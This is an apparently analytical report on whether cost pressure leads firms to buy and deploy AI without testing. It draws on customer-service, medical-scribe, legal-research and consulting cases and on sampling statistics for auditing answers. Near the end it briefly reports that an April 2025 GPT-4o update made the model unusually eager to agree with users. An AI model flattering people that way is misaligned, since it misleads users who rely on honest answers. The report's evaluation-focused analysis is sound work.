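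Klarna never went back to its old way of working. Within days, its CEO, Siemiatkowski, disputed reports of a retreat and said AI was getting more customer service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. By November 2025, he said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, CX Dive reports. In early 2026, Klarna said its total headcount had fallen by 49 per cent since 2022 while its revenue had doubled.

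Klarna therefore took about 15 months to acknowledge a problem, and its chief executive announced it, not a customer or a regulator. He gave no measurement of the decline. The published figures on satisfaction and repeat inquiries had indicated the opposite, so either they did not capture the problem or it developed later, perhaps as the company moved harder questions to the assistant.

Siemiatkowski's remark is unusually direct evidence that attention to cost can lower the quality of AI service, but it doesn't show that price competition led Klarna to focus on cost. Klarna introduced the assistant while preparing to sell shares to the public, so it may have wanted to impress investors more than to undercut rivals.

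### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision to cut jobs much faster. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that in July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 in customer service, where an AI voice bot would take over the work. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that, according to the union, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

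Staff said calls were in fact increasing. Managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, complaining that the bank would not be open about call volumes. In August, the bank withdrew the 45 cuts and apologised. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

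Both sides may have been right about the calls. If a bot handles 2,000 calls a week but customers make 3,000 more than before, agents are still busier. The extra calls could have come from people the bot had failed to help, or they could have been unrelated to the bot.

The error came to light within about a month because the workers whose jobs were at risk could see how busy the phones were, and their union could take the bank to a tribunal. This showed them the workload but not how often the bot was wrong, which neither side published. If the bot had quoted the wrong fee to callers who believed it, they would have hung up satisfied, and the fall in calls would have supported the bank's case for cutting jobs.

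### AI that assists people

Some of the best evidence that AI improves customer service comes from systems that advise human agents. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond covered 5,172 support agents for a large software company, many of whom worked for outsourcing firms in the Philippines. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with those still waiting.

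Customer service agents with the AI assistant solved 15 per cent more problems per hour. Less experienced agents gained the most, improving in both speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often.

The assistant used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, a family of models from 2020, so the study is a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. The arrangement was also safer than full automation, because a human agent read each suggestion and could reject it before the customer saw it.

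Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) tested the use of AI in hiring call-centre workers. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer, 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to still be there after a month. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

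The employer in this experiment could check the result by counting how many new workers stayed, although retention is a weak measure of how well they did the job. Saving money on interviews caused no detectable drop in quality in the experiment.

### AI that answers customers itself

In August 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba tested an AI agent that dealt with customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on the experiment, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The agent handled standard questions, about 6 per cent of the total. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent on these chats and answer the rest themselves, while the other 345 answered everything.

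On the standard questions, chats became 17 per cent shorter, and customers were no more likely to contact the company again about the same problem within a week. But they rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Workers with the agent also had more time for their other chats, and customers rated those 0.09 points higher.

Across all chats, service became 3 per cent faster with no significant change in ratings. A manager who looked only at these overall figures would have missed the decline on standard questions. Company-wide satisfaction scores similarly diluted the effect of offshoring on the people who called. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended. It may have thought the overall result acceptable, or decided before it had the results.

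In 65 per cent of the chats that the AI agent handled, people took over, either because monitoring software alerted them or because they chose to. The table compares each kind of chat with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| How the chat went | Share of AI chats | Length | Repeat contact within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −65% | No significant change | −0.86 |
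| Software found a problem too hard for the AI | 44% | +19% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weakly significant) | −0.52 |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |

The researchers matched these chats on 12 characteristics but could not randomly assign customers to become frustrated, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

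Human supervision worked when workers stepped in early. Once a customer was angry, workers replied more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the workers had given up on chats that seemed impossible to fix. Pay may have contributed, because Alibaba paid workers by the number of standard chats they handled but adjusted pay for quality on other chats.

Customers gave low ratings even to chats that the AI finished alone, although they contacted the company again no more often than other customers did. Wang and colleagues conclude that customers probably disliked the AI's manner, and that its solutions were as good as a person's. This is plausible, but some customers may have given up, and others may have followed bad advice without realising within a week that it was bad. The ratings also cover only 17 per cent of all chats.

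More recent systems come closer to human agents on satisfaction. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes live tests of five AI agents and compares them with expert human agents, using a score based on how willing customers are to recommend the service after a contact. Four came within about 1 to 10 points of the experts. The fifth, which helped people with overdue loans, scored 23.6 points below them, even after changes that had raised its score by 40 points.

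A borrower who accepts a repayment plan may not know that a cheaper one was available. The 23.6-point gap measures how customers felt about the conversation, so an agent might close it by being pleasant, even if it offered everyone an expensive plan.

### What an AI answer costs

An AI answer now costs roughly half as much as one from an offshore agent. The Philippine outsourcing industry earns about $21,000 a year per worker. If each worker works 1,800 hours a year and handles six customers an hour, the client pays about $1.94 per contact. Intercom charges $0.99 for each contact its AI agent resolves. The comparison is rough because the industry's revenue also includes office work other than calls.

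Companies save more when AI replaces workers in richer countries. Klarna expected to gain $40 million by having AI do the work of 700 agents, or about $57,000 per agent. Companies that have already moved their calls abroad have less to gain from AI.

The price of AI may also rise. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 AI will cost more than $3 for each problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore agents cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, vendors to stop subsidising their prices, and companies to use AI for harder questions. Catalini and colleagues, however, expect AI work to keep getting cheaper. If Gartner is right, companies that laid off their agents to save money will have to choose between paying more and rebuilding their teams.

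At current prices, paying a person to check every answer would use up most of what an AI agent saves, but checking a sample would use very little. If an agent resolves 100,000 contacts a month and saves $0.95 on each, it saves $95,000 a month. Having an offshore worker spend three minutes checking each answer would cost about $58,000. Checking a random sample of 1,500 answers, enough for a good estimate of the error rate, would cost less than $900. Cost pressure can therefore explain why a company doesn't check every answer, but it doesn't explain a failure to measure the error rate.

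Much of the recorded pressure to adopt AI comes from inside companies. In October 2025, 91 per cent of service leaders told Gartner (2026) that their executives were pressing them to use it. By spring 2026, spending on AI had risen by 38 per cent while total service budgets had grown by 2 per cent (Gartner, 2026). If AI had previously taken a tenth of the budget, spending on everything else, including the people who might check the AI, would have had to fall by 2 per cent.

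*AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4 per cent of the 275 leaders surveyed in summer 2026 had achieved the return they expected from AI. Executives may be adopting AI in response to competitors, but the surveys do not separate that motive from enthusiasm or pressure from investors.

### Lower rates and unseen AI in outsourcing

When an outsourcing firm's agents use AI to serve more customers, the firm can keep the gain or pass it on to clients through lower prices. The 2022 Philippine plan implied revenue of $23,600 per worker in 2028. The new forecast implies between $23,400 and $23,600, based on pairing its lower revenue and worker estimates together and its higher ones together. If suppliers expected each worker to serve more customers at the same price per contact, revenue per worker should have risen. This suggests that they either expect little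 from AI or expect clients to take most of the gain. Contract prices are rarely public, so this is hard to test directly.

How clients pay also affects whether they learn that AI is doing the work. Clients most commonly pay for each hour an agent is logged in, so a supplier that replaces an agent with AI loses revenue unless it renegotiates the contract. During the renegotiation, the client can ask how the AI will be tested and who will review its answers.

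A supplier paid per completed contact keeps what it saves by using AI, so it has less reason to tell the client about the change. Unless the contract requires disclosure, a bank could pay for human service and receive AI without knowing it. A service-level agreement written for human agents might not help, because an AI agent can meet the targets for waiting time and call length while giving wrong answers that the agreement doesn't cover.

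### Errors that customers notice and errors they don't

Customers know when a chatbot gives no answer, repeats itself or refuses to pass them to a person. In a survey of 3,566 customers in early 2026, Gartner (2026) found that 50 per cent thought AI made service easier, but 87 per cent said companies that use it must let them reach a human. Complaints about this can change what companies do, and in 2025 Klarna promised customers access to a person.

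Customers are less likely to notice when an answer misstates a policy or leaves out something they are entitled to. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 cases from chatbots in real use. Nearly half the questions involved several company policies, and 29 per cent of the answers to those were wrong, compared with 9.4 per cent when only one policy was involved. Overall, about 19 per cent of the answers were wrong. Some of these mistakes, such as refusing to answer a permitted question, would have been obvious to customers, so the share that went unnoticed must be lower.

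A shopper who asks whether they can return a sale item bought online to a local shop needs an answer that combines the rules on sales with the rules on shop returns. Liu and colleagues tested current models on questions like this for 30 invented companies. Five models got 2 to 4 per cent of single-rule questions wrong, but 16 to 49 per cent of questions that required combining rules. The researchers chose combinations likely to cause errors, so the higher figures do not estimate how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

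The measures companies usually publish record the errors customers notice. For instance, PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports a large improvement in speed, but speed does not measure whether the answers were right. The table shows how a wrong answer that the customer believes affects each common measure.

| Measure | Example | Effect of a wrong answer the customer believes |
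|---|---|---|
| Handling time | L'Oréal, Klarna | None, or an apparent improvement if the conversation ends sooner |
| Repeat contacts | Klarna, Alibaba | None, unless the customer finds out in time |
| Customer rating | Klarna, Alibaba | Probably none |
| Resolved conversations | Intercom | Counts as a success |
| Review of answers against company policy | Liu and colleagues | Counts as an error |

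Customers are also less likely to discover errors that favour the company. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. He learned of the mistake when the airline refused to pay. If the chatbot had wrongly told him that he didn't qualify for a discount, he would have paid the full fare and had no reason to complain.

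## Purchases of AI without testing, and whether price was the cause

A company that waits for complaints will miss the errors that its customers believe, but it can check for errors before it buys. Ontario, Canada, did this when it chose AI systems to write doctors' notes. Reviewers found mistakes in the notes from all 20 vendors that the province went on to approve.

### Ontario's AI scribes

An AI scribe records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note. CHCH reports that Ontario's doctors had long asked for help with paperwork, and the health ministry partly funded a programme to supply them with scribes. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved vendors. Since April 2025, doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists have been able to buy from the list, though they may also buy elsewhere.

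*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) describes the purchase. Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Each bidder ran them through its software and sent back the notes, which medical professionals reviewed. The table shows what the reviewers found.

| Error in the notes | Vendors, out of the 20 approved |
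|---|---|
| Invented content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one consultation | 17 |
| Missed such details in both consultations | 6 |

Some notes included the finding "no masses", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Another doctor who later read such a note might decide not to check for them.

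The test may have made the scribes look better than they were. Vendors produced the notes with no reviewer watching, so they could have run each recording several times and sent in the best result. They had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes, but picking the best of several involves no editing. A scribe that records the wrong drug six times in ten has a 92 per cent chance of getting it right at least once in five attempts.

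Two consultations are also too few to measure an error rate. A scribe that makes a serious mistake in one note out of five would make none in two consultations 64 per cent of the time.

### How little accuracy counted

Supply Ontario scored each bidder out of 530 points and approved those with at least 371. The table combines some of the smaller criteria.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of approved vendors |
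|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security, including outside reports | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Format of the notes | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

No criterion had a minimum score. A vendor that scored zero for the accuracy of its notes could lose another 139 points elsewhere and still pass. A vendor with no presence in Ontario would have needed every other point available, because Ontario presence was worth 159 of the 530 points and the passing score was 371.

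Accuracy counted for slightly more than 4 per cent of the score if vendors' promises are included. The points for format depended partly on whether vendors monitored and improved the accuracy of their notes. In an earlier stage, vendors had to declare that their notes were comprehensive. Supply Ontario cited these mandatory requirements when it rejected the auditors' advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, but it agreed to set minimum scores in future.

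Price had little influence on the result. The 28 points that covered pricing options also covered the interface, training and several other matters, so price counted for at most 5 per cent and probably less.

The auditors also found that 11 of the 20 vendors had not supplied an outside security audit or certificate, and five had not supplied assessments of security threats and privacy risks. Vendors could give a later date for supplying these documents, and all of them declared that they had the necessary paperwork. The missing documents concern the safety of patients' data, so they would not have revealed a wrong drug in a note. But going without them shows the same willingness to take the vendor's word. In *If AI scribes were the test run*, published in Healthy Debate, Ontario doctors consider this reliance on unverified claims the audit's most important finding.

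### Whether doctors catch the errors

The minister responsible for procurement, Stephen Crawford, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). He also said, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, that the errors happened while the province was choosing between scribes, not in appointments. That is true, but the province then approved the products that made those errors. The scribes may have improved since, though the audit includes no test of them in use.

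Doctors are well placed to check these notes because they took part in the conversation. A doctor who prescribed one drug should notice if the note names another. Missing details are harder to spot, especially for a doctor who reviews the whole day's notes in the evening. OntarioMD, an organisation that advises doctors on technology, told doctors to check each note, but they did not have to confirm that they had done so.

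Accuracy should have carried more weight even if doctors caught every mistake, because the province bought the scribes to save doctors time, and correcting notes takes up some of that time. If doctors miss a mistake, the patient bears most of the harm and is unlikely to read the note. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, told reporters that she had alerted her own doctor, who was using a scribe (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026), but few other patients would know to do so.

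### A detector little better than a coin toss

Workado, an American company, sold software that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Its customers had only its advertising to go on, whereas Ontario had test results but gave them little weight. Workado claimed more than 98 per cent accuracy across all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found the software 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC said the company had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing.

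Customers could easily have discovered this by giving the detector 20 texts, half written by colleagues and half by ChatGPT. A detector that is right 98 per cent of the time will almost always judge at least 18 correctly, while one that is right 53 per cent of the time will do so about once in 2,000 attempts. In ordinary use, however, customers submit texts because they don't know who wrote them, so they never learn whether the answer was right.

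The FTC made its order final on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The FTC says Workado must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence, and email eligible customers about the settlement.

False claims of this kind can harm competition even without pressure on price. An honest vendor that advertises 80 per cent looks worse than a dishonest one that advertises 98, even if both charge the same. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers. But the FTC did not say that Workado exaggerated to match a rival's price, or that it skipped tests to save money.

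### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Buyers can also receive AI-generated work without knowing it. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system it uses to penalise jobseekers on benefits. Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited academic papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, as Fortune (2025) reported.

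Letters that the department later released show that it learned of the problem in August, when a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns. The academic said that Deloitte had attributed two invented books to a real legal scholar and had cited an article in support of a position that the article argued against.

The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used it to summarise a court case and complete citations, and acknowledged in a letter to Australia's finance department that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that nobody had told it that AI was the cause, and demanded a refund of the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, or roughly 22 per cent.

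Deloitte corrected the report and said that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. A reader can check a citation in a library catalogue within minutes, but judging whether Deloitte was right about the computer system would take another expert review. The invented books were therefore discovered because they were the easiest part of the work to check. They are a reason to doubt the rest of the report, but they do not show that it was wrong.

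Price competition is a weak explanation for this case. The department did not choose a cheap, unknown supplier, and Deloitte had a reputation to protect, which should have made it careful according to Klein and Leffler's theory. Deloitte may have wanted to save staff time on a contract it had already won, but the letters don't mention pressure on its fee. According to the letters, its staff broke the firm's own policy on telling clients about AI, which suggests carelessness within a team more than a company decision to compete on cost.

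### Legal research tools and their advertising

Lawyers can check an AI's citations more easily than most buyers can check the work of theirs, and vendors of legal AI have made unusually specific promises. *Legal RAG Hallucinations* lists several from 2023. LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its method avoided hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements). Both companies' tools look up legal documents before answering.

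*Hallucination‐Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that study, found that the companies' tools still hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. They did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but fell far short of the advertised quality. The tested versions are now out of date.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Stanford researchers, tested a newer kind of tool that compares the laws of all 50 American states. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Always answering yes would have been right half the time. Westlaw's tool was right 58 per cent of the time and LexisNexis's 64 per cent. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped to build, was right 83 per cent of the time.

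The answers the researchers used for marking were also incomplete. Government lawyers had compiled them over more than six months, but STARA found 135 legal provisions the lawyers had missed. Counting these raised STARA's score to 92 per cent. The researchers did not recheck the commercial tools' answers as thoroughly, so those scores are less certain. They also had to shorten the background to their questions for Westlaw's tool, which accepts only 300 characters.

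The commercial tools' main advantage was speed. Both companies advertised large time savings, and LexisNexis promised surveys in minutes. STARA took over three hours for one question across all states, or about 50 minutes when it ran several tasks at once. But the LexisNexis tool found only 29 per cent of the laws it should have found. A law firm can quickly see that a tool is fast, but may never learn which states it left out. This fits the theory's prediction that sellers compete on the qualities buyers can see, although the visible quality here was speed and the study does not compare prices.

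Law firms could have found some of these problems without knowing the right answers. The LexisNexis tool gave different answers to 12 of 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50.

### What happens when vendors' tools face a test

Vendors do compete on accuracy once someone measures it, at least when the results favour them. After the first Stanford results appeared, LexisNexis announced in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) that its tool gave accurate answers more than three times as often as a Thomson Reuters product. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* promotes a favourable result from Vals AI, a firm that tests AI systems, for another of the company's tools.

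Neither company chose to take part in Vals AI's later test of legal research, according to LawNext (2025). A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for tools like its. Lawyers choosing between the three largest platforms therefore had no results from this test to compare. The four products that took part, including ChatGPT, were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for lawyers working without AI.

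More recent results show rapid improvement, but also that a mostly correct answer can still fail. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that AI met every requirement on 48 per cent of tasks in one legal research test in July 2026 and on 55 per cent in October. On a harder test of whole legal matters, the share rose from about 7 per cent in May to 25 per cent in October. Yet in June the best general-purpose model met about 83 per cent of the harder test's individual requirements. If errors were spread at random, a lawyer who checked five points in such work would find nothing wrong 39 per cent of the time.

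Results also vary widely between systems. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems built for research. The best system made at least one unsupported or false statement in 8 per cent of its answers about a national civil code and 20 per cent of its answers about European privacy law. Some others did so in nearly half their answers.

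Some lawyers rely on AI tools without checking the output, even though a judge may punish them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. A federal court reviewed one of these matters in October 2026, in which the person who wrote the filings admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The count includes people representing themselves, and it will grow as more people use AI, so it does not show that the tools are getting worse.

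### Five other explanations

If price competition is the cause, firms should test least where profits are thin, buyers choose mainly on price, and someone else bears the loss from errors. The table shows the different patterns expected from other causes.

| Explanation | What it predicts that price competition does not |
|---|---|
| Buyers did not know how to test | Even buyers who would bear the whole loss fail to test, and they start once someone gives them a method |
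| Fear of falling behind | Firms hurry even when AI saves them no money |
| Pressure from investors or managers | Firms launch AI to meet a share sale, a budget or an executive's promise, even if they have no rivals |
| Procurement rules | Buyers without rivals disregard bad results, and their choices change when the scoring changes |
| A reasonable choice to learn by using | Firms start with low-risk work, measure the errors and withdraw what fails |

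Ontario fits the explanation about procurement rules best. Under Supply Ontario's rules, a serious warning from medical reviewers lowered a score by only a few points out of 530. Supply Ontario has no competitor that could win its customers by buying cheaper scribes, so competition among buyers cannot explain its decision. It also gave price very little weight, though a public agency may want to save money even without competitors.

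The rules don't give the reasons for those weights. Giving 30 per cent to a presence in Ontario looks like an effort to support local business, which is a political aim. Competition may also have affected the vendors, since a bidder with money to spend could gain far more points from local offices and partnerships than from better notes. The 20 approved vendors now compete for doctors, a stage the audit doesn't cover, and doctors may compare prices on the assumption that the province has checked the quality.

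Ignorance explains only part of the Ontario case, because the reviewers recognised the errors. The agency seems to have been less sure how to test for bias, since it asked vendors to describe their methods but not to show results. Other public buyers knew more. In April 2025, when Ontario's list opened, England's health service told hospitals to use only scribes that vendors had registered as medical devices. Ignorance better explains the purchases by Workado's customers, who could have tested the detector on texts of known origin but may not have thought to.

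Lawyers who file citations invented by AI know how to look up a case. Price competition could make them hurry, for example if clients pay a low fixed fee. But misplaced trust in the AI is a more natural explanation, because the lawyers themselves face the penalty.

Fear of falling behind is easy to confuse with price pressure because both come from competition. In interviews for *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025), people described the stress of seeing a competitor show off its uses of AI when they did not even have a prototype. A company in that position wants AI whether or not it lowers costs. It may skip testing to deploy sooner, and higher profit margins would not remove the pressure.

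Managers can have their own reasons to hurry. CIO Dive reports that 61 per cent of executives surveyed by the AI company Writer feared losing their jobs if they failed to lead their organisation through the move to AI. Such managers are judged on whether the AI launches, while its hidden errors may appear years later. Klarna's preparations to sell shares and Commonwealth Bank's hurried job cuts fit this explanation at least as well as they fit price competition.

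Starting without a full test can also be sensible, because a company may learn more from a month of low-risk use than from a long trial with invented questions. Companies that skip full tests for this reason would be cautious about where they use AI. In a survey that Fortune (2025) describes, 43 per cent of respondents said they trusted AI agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39 per cent restricted them to supervised or less important work.

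But a company that doesn't measure errors can't learn much from them. Gradient Flow (2025) found that only 48 per cent of organisations monitored their deployed AI for accuracy, changes in performance and misuse. Ontario's doctors might have provided excellent evidence by correcting their notes if someone had collected the corrections and used them to compare the scribes, but the auditors describe no system for doing this.

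### What surveys show about competition

Many firms say in surveys that they feel hurried. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) found that 85 per cent of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting of AI. This doesn't mean that their checks were inadequate, because exhaustive vetting may cost more than it is worth. Gradient Flow found that 45 per cent of respondents, and 56 per cent of technical leaders, called pressure to ship quickly the main obstacle to governing AI well.

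People who build the systems are more critical. According to eCommerceNews Australia, three-quarters of the software developers and engineers in a 2026 survey of 260 technology practitioners at large organisations thought their employer had deployed AI agents before it was fully prepared. None of these figures separates pressure to cut prices from pressure to launch first or satisfy a manager.

Researchers have studied related questions but have not answered this one. The survey in *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (2026) measures competitive pressure to adopt AI, but not whether that pressure leads firms to test it less. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) examines disputes over safety at major AI developers under intense competition. It covers companies that make AI, not buyers, and it cannot show how much competition contributed to the disputes because it includes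 no similar companies under little pressure.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier research, finds that staff often get funding for responsible AI work by pointing to existing or expected regulation. This supports the theory's claim that firms check more when errors could harm them. The finding doesn't show whether firms with more rivals check less.

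No survey or market study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how thoroughly firms test AI under strong and weak price competition. Such a study would need data on each firm's profit margin, number of rivals and AI tests, and on how its customers choose. If 50 per cent of firms under weak price competition and 40 per cent of those under strong price competition tested their AI properly, researchers would need about 385 firms in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

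The known cases cannot fill this gap, because they became public in unusual ways. Ontario has an auditor who can demand documents, Deloitte's client published the report, and legal tools attract researchers who know the law. A small firm that buys the cheapest AI agent in a crowded market has no public auditor, and its customers may never see enough to complain. Price pressure could therefore be common among such firms without appearing in the public record.

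## How buyers test and monitor outsourced work and AI

A firm with no public auditor to rely on has to check its suppliers' work itself. Companies that outsource customer service have done this for decades, mostly by listening to a small sample of recorded calls. They can check an AI agent in much the same way, and in some respects far more cheaply.

### Scoring recorded calls

A reviewer plays back a recorded call and scores the agent on a form, with points for confirming the caller's identity, understanding the problem, giving correct information and staying polite. The total can hide a serious mistake. On a form with 20 items worth five points each, an agent who misstates the refund policy but does everything else right scores 95 out of 100. Many call centres therefore fail a call outright for certain errors.

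Some reviewers are stricter than others, so call centres have several of them score the same call separately and discuss the differences. The client's staff may also rescore calls that the supplier has already scored, because a supplier has a reason to be lenient when scoring its own work. But when most calls are fine, close agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that their scores are accurate, because two reviewers who each failed 5 per cent of calls at random would agree on more than 90 per cent of them.

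Most call centres review only a few of each agent's calls. Vonage, which sells call-centre software, considers it acceptable to review 1 to 4 per cent, or four to eight calls per agent per month at many centres. Robinson's *Most Contact Centres Monitor Less Than Six Calls Per Agent Every Month* reports a 2013 poll of 115 people in which about two-thirds said they reviewed six or fewer. The poll is old, but reviewers' time is still the main constraint. In Call Centre Helper's *Determining the Right Number of Calls Analysed*, the only reviewer at a centre with 50 seats describes checking 15 calls a month for each agent. That is 750 calls, which would take 125 hours at ten minutes each.

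A handful of calls is too few to judge a call-centre agent. Verint's *QM Assessments* uses the example of an agent who takes 1,400 calls a month. To estimate that agent's error rate to within ten percentage points with 90 per cent confidence, the standard formula requires a sample of up to 65 calls. To estimate it to within five points with 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires up to 302.

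Voxjar's *Call Center QA Sampling* argues that problems arise when managers use one small sample to answer several questions. A client that reviews six calls from each of 200 agents has 1,200 calls in all. If 4 per cent of them contain errors, the client can estimate the whole centre's error rate to within about one percentage point, but six calls are too few to judge any one agent reliably.

### Mystery callers, surveys and targets

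Some clients also hire mystery callers, who pretend to be customers and ask questions whose answers the client already knows. The client can then check whether the agent's answer is right, which a reviewer of recorded calls may not know. But each test takes up a caller's time and an agent's time, so clients can run only a few, and an experienced agent may realise from an odd question that the call is a test.

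Surveys are cheaper, but customers who believed a wrong answer will rate it as highly as a right one. Another common measure is first-contact resolution, which Splunk's *Call Center Analytics & Metrics for Success* defines as the percentage of inquiries resolved in a single contact. It recommends having agents record this during the call, though they have an obvious reason to record success, or asking customers afterwards. Counting repeat calls is more objective, but it misses customers who gave up.

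A common target in service-level agreements is to answer 80 per cent of calls within 20 seconds. Once a caller has waited longer than that, the supplier has missed the target for that call and does better against the target by answering a newer one. Clients can also require a minimum quality score, but then it matters who picks the calls and who scores them.

### What a clean sample shows

If the true error rate is p, the chance that a reviewer finds no errors in the transcripts of n randomly chosen contacts is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so a reviewer who finds no errors can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n. At that confidence level, 60 transcripts without an error rule out only rates above 5 per cent, and ruling out rates above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

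For very small samples, the exact formula gives a somewhat lower limit than 3/n. If an agent's six reviewed calls were all correct, the limit is 39 per cent, so the agent could still be giving wrong answers in more than a third of calls.

If the sample contains one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the buyer needs about 95 contacts to keep it at 5 per cent. The limit is also higher if reviewers miss errors. If they notice only half the wrong answers, the limit for a clean sample doubles to 6/n, so 60 clean transcripts are consistent with an error rate of up to 10 per cent.

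The table shows what it would cost to judge one version of an AI agent and to judge 200 human agents separately, if a review takes three minutes and a reviewer costs $30 an hour.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean contacts needed | One AI version | 200 human agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 60 | $90 | $18,000 |
| Above 1% | 300 | $450 | $90,000 |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | $4,500 | $900,000 |

The comparison is a little unfair to people, because a client that only wants the centre's average can pool the agents' calls too. But pooling hides the worst agents. If 190 agents make errors in 1 per cent of calls and the other ten in 40 per cent, the average is about 3 per cent, but those ten agents cause about two-thirds of the errors.

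An AI agent can have weak topics in the same way. A topic that makes up 0.5 per cent of contacts will appear about 15 times in a sample of 3,000. Even if all 15 answers are right, the error rate on that topic could be as high as 18 per cent.

But the buyer can test the AI on the topic before customers raise it. It can write 300 questions with known answers and put them to the AI in an afternoon. This is mystery calling at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. The buyer can also repeat the questions after every change, while human agents would soon remember them.

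### Models that change without notice

A test is useful only while customers get the AI that the buyer tested. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model unusually eager to agree with people, then reversed it within four days. The model kept the same name throughout, so users could not tell which version they had, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026).

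Ristea and Mavroudis also measured how often the system behind a model name changes. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same request 69,600 times, split equally among six OpenAI model names. Each reply included a code that, according to OpenAI, identifies the configuration that produced it. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no single code appeared in more than 19 per cent of any name's replies. The codes also varied for the four names that included a date, which buyers often take to mean that the model is fixed.

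A new code may reflect only different hardware or software, so these results don't show that the quality of the answers changed. But they do mean a buyer can't use the codes to decide when to test again. OpenAI now lists the code as deprecated, and its newer developer interface leaves it out.

Frequent updates to an AI agent make human review expensive again. If a vendor updated its agent every two weeks and the buyer read 3,000 transcripts each time, the reviews would take 3,900 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. Rerunning questions with known answers would cost much less, provided a program can grade the agent's replies.

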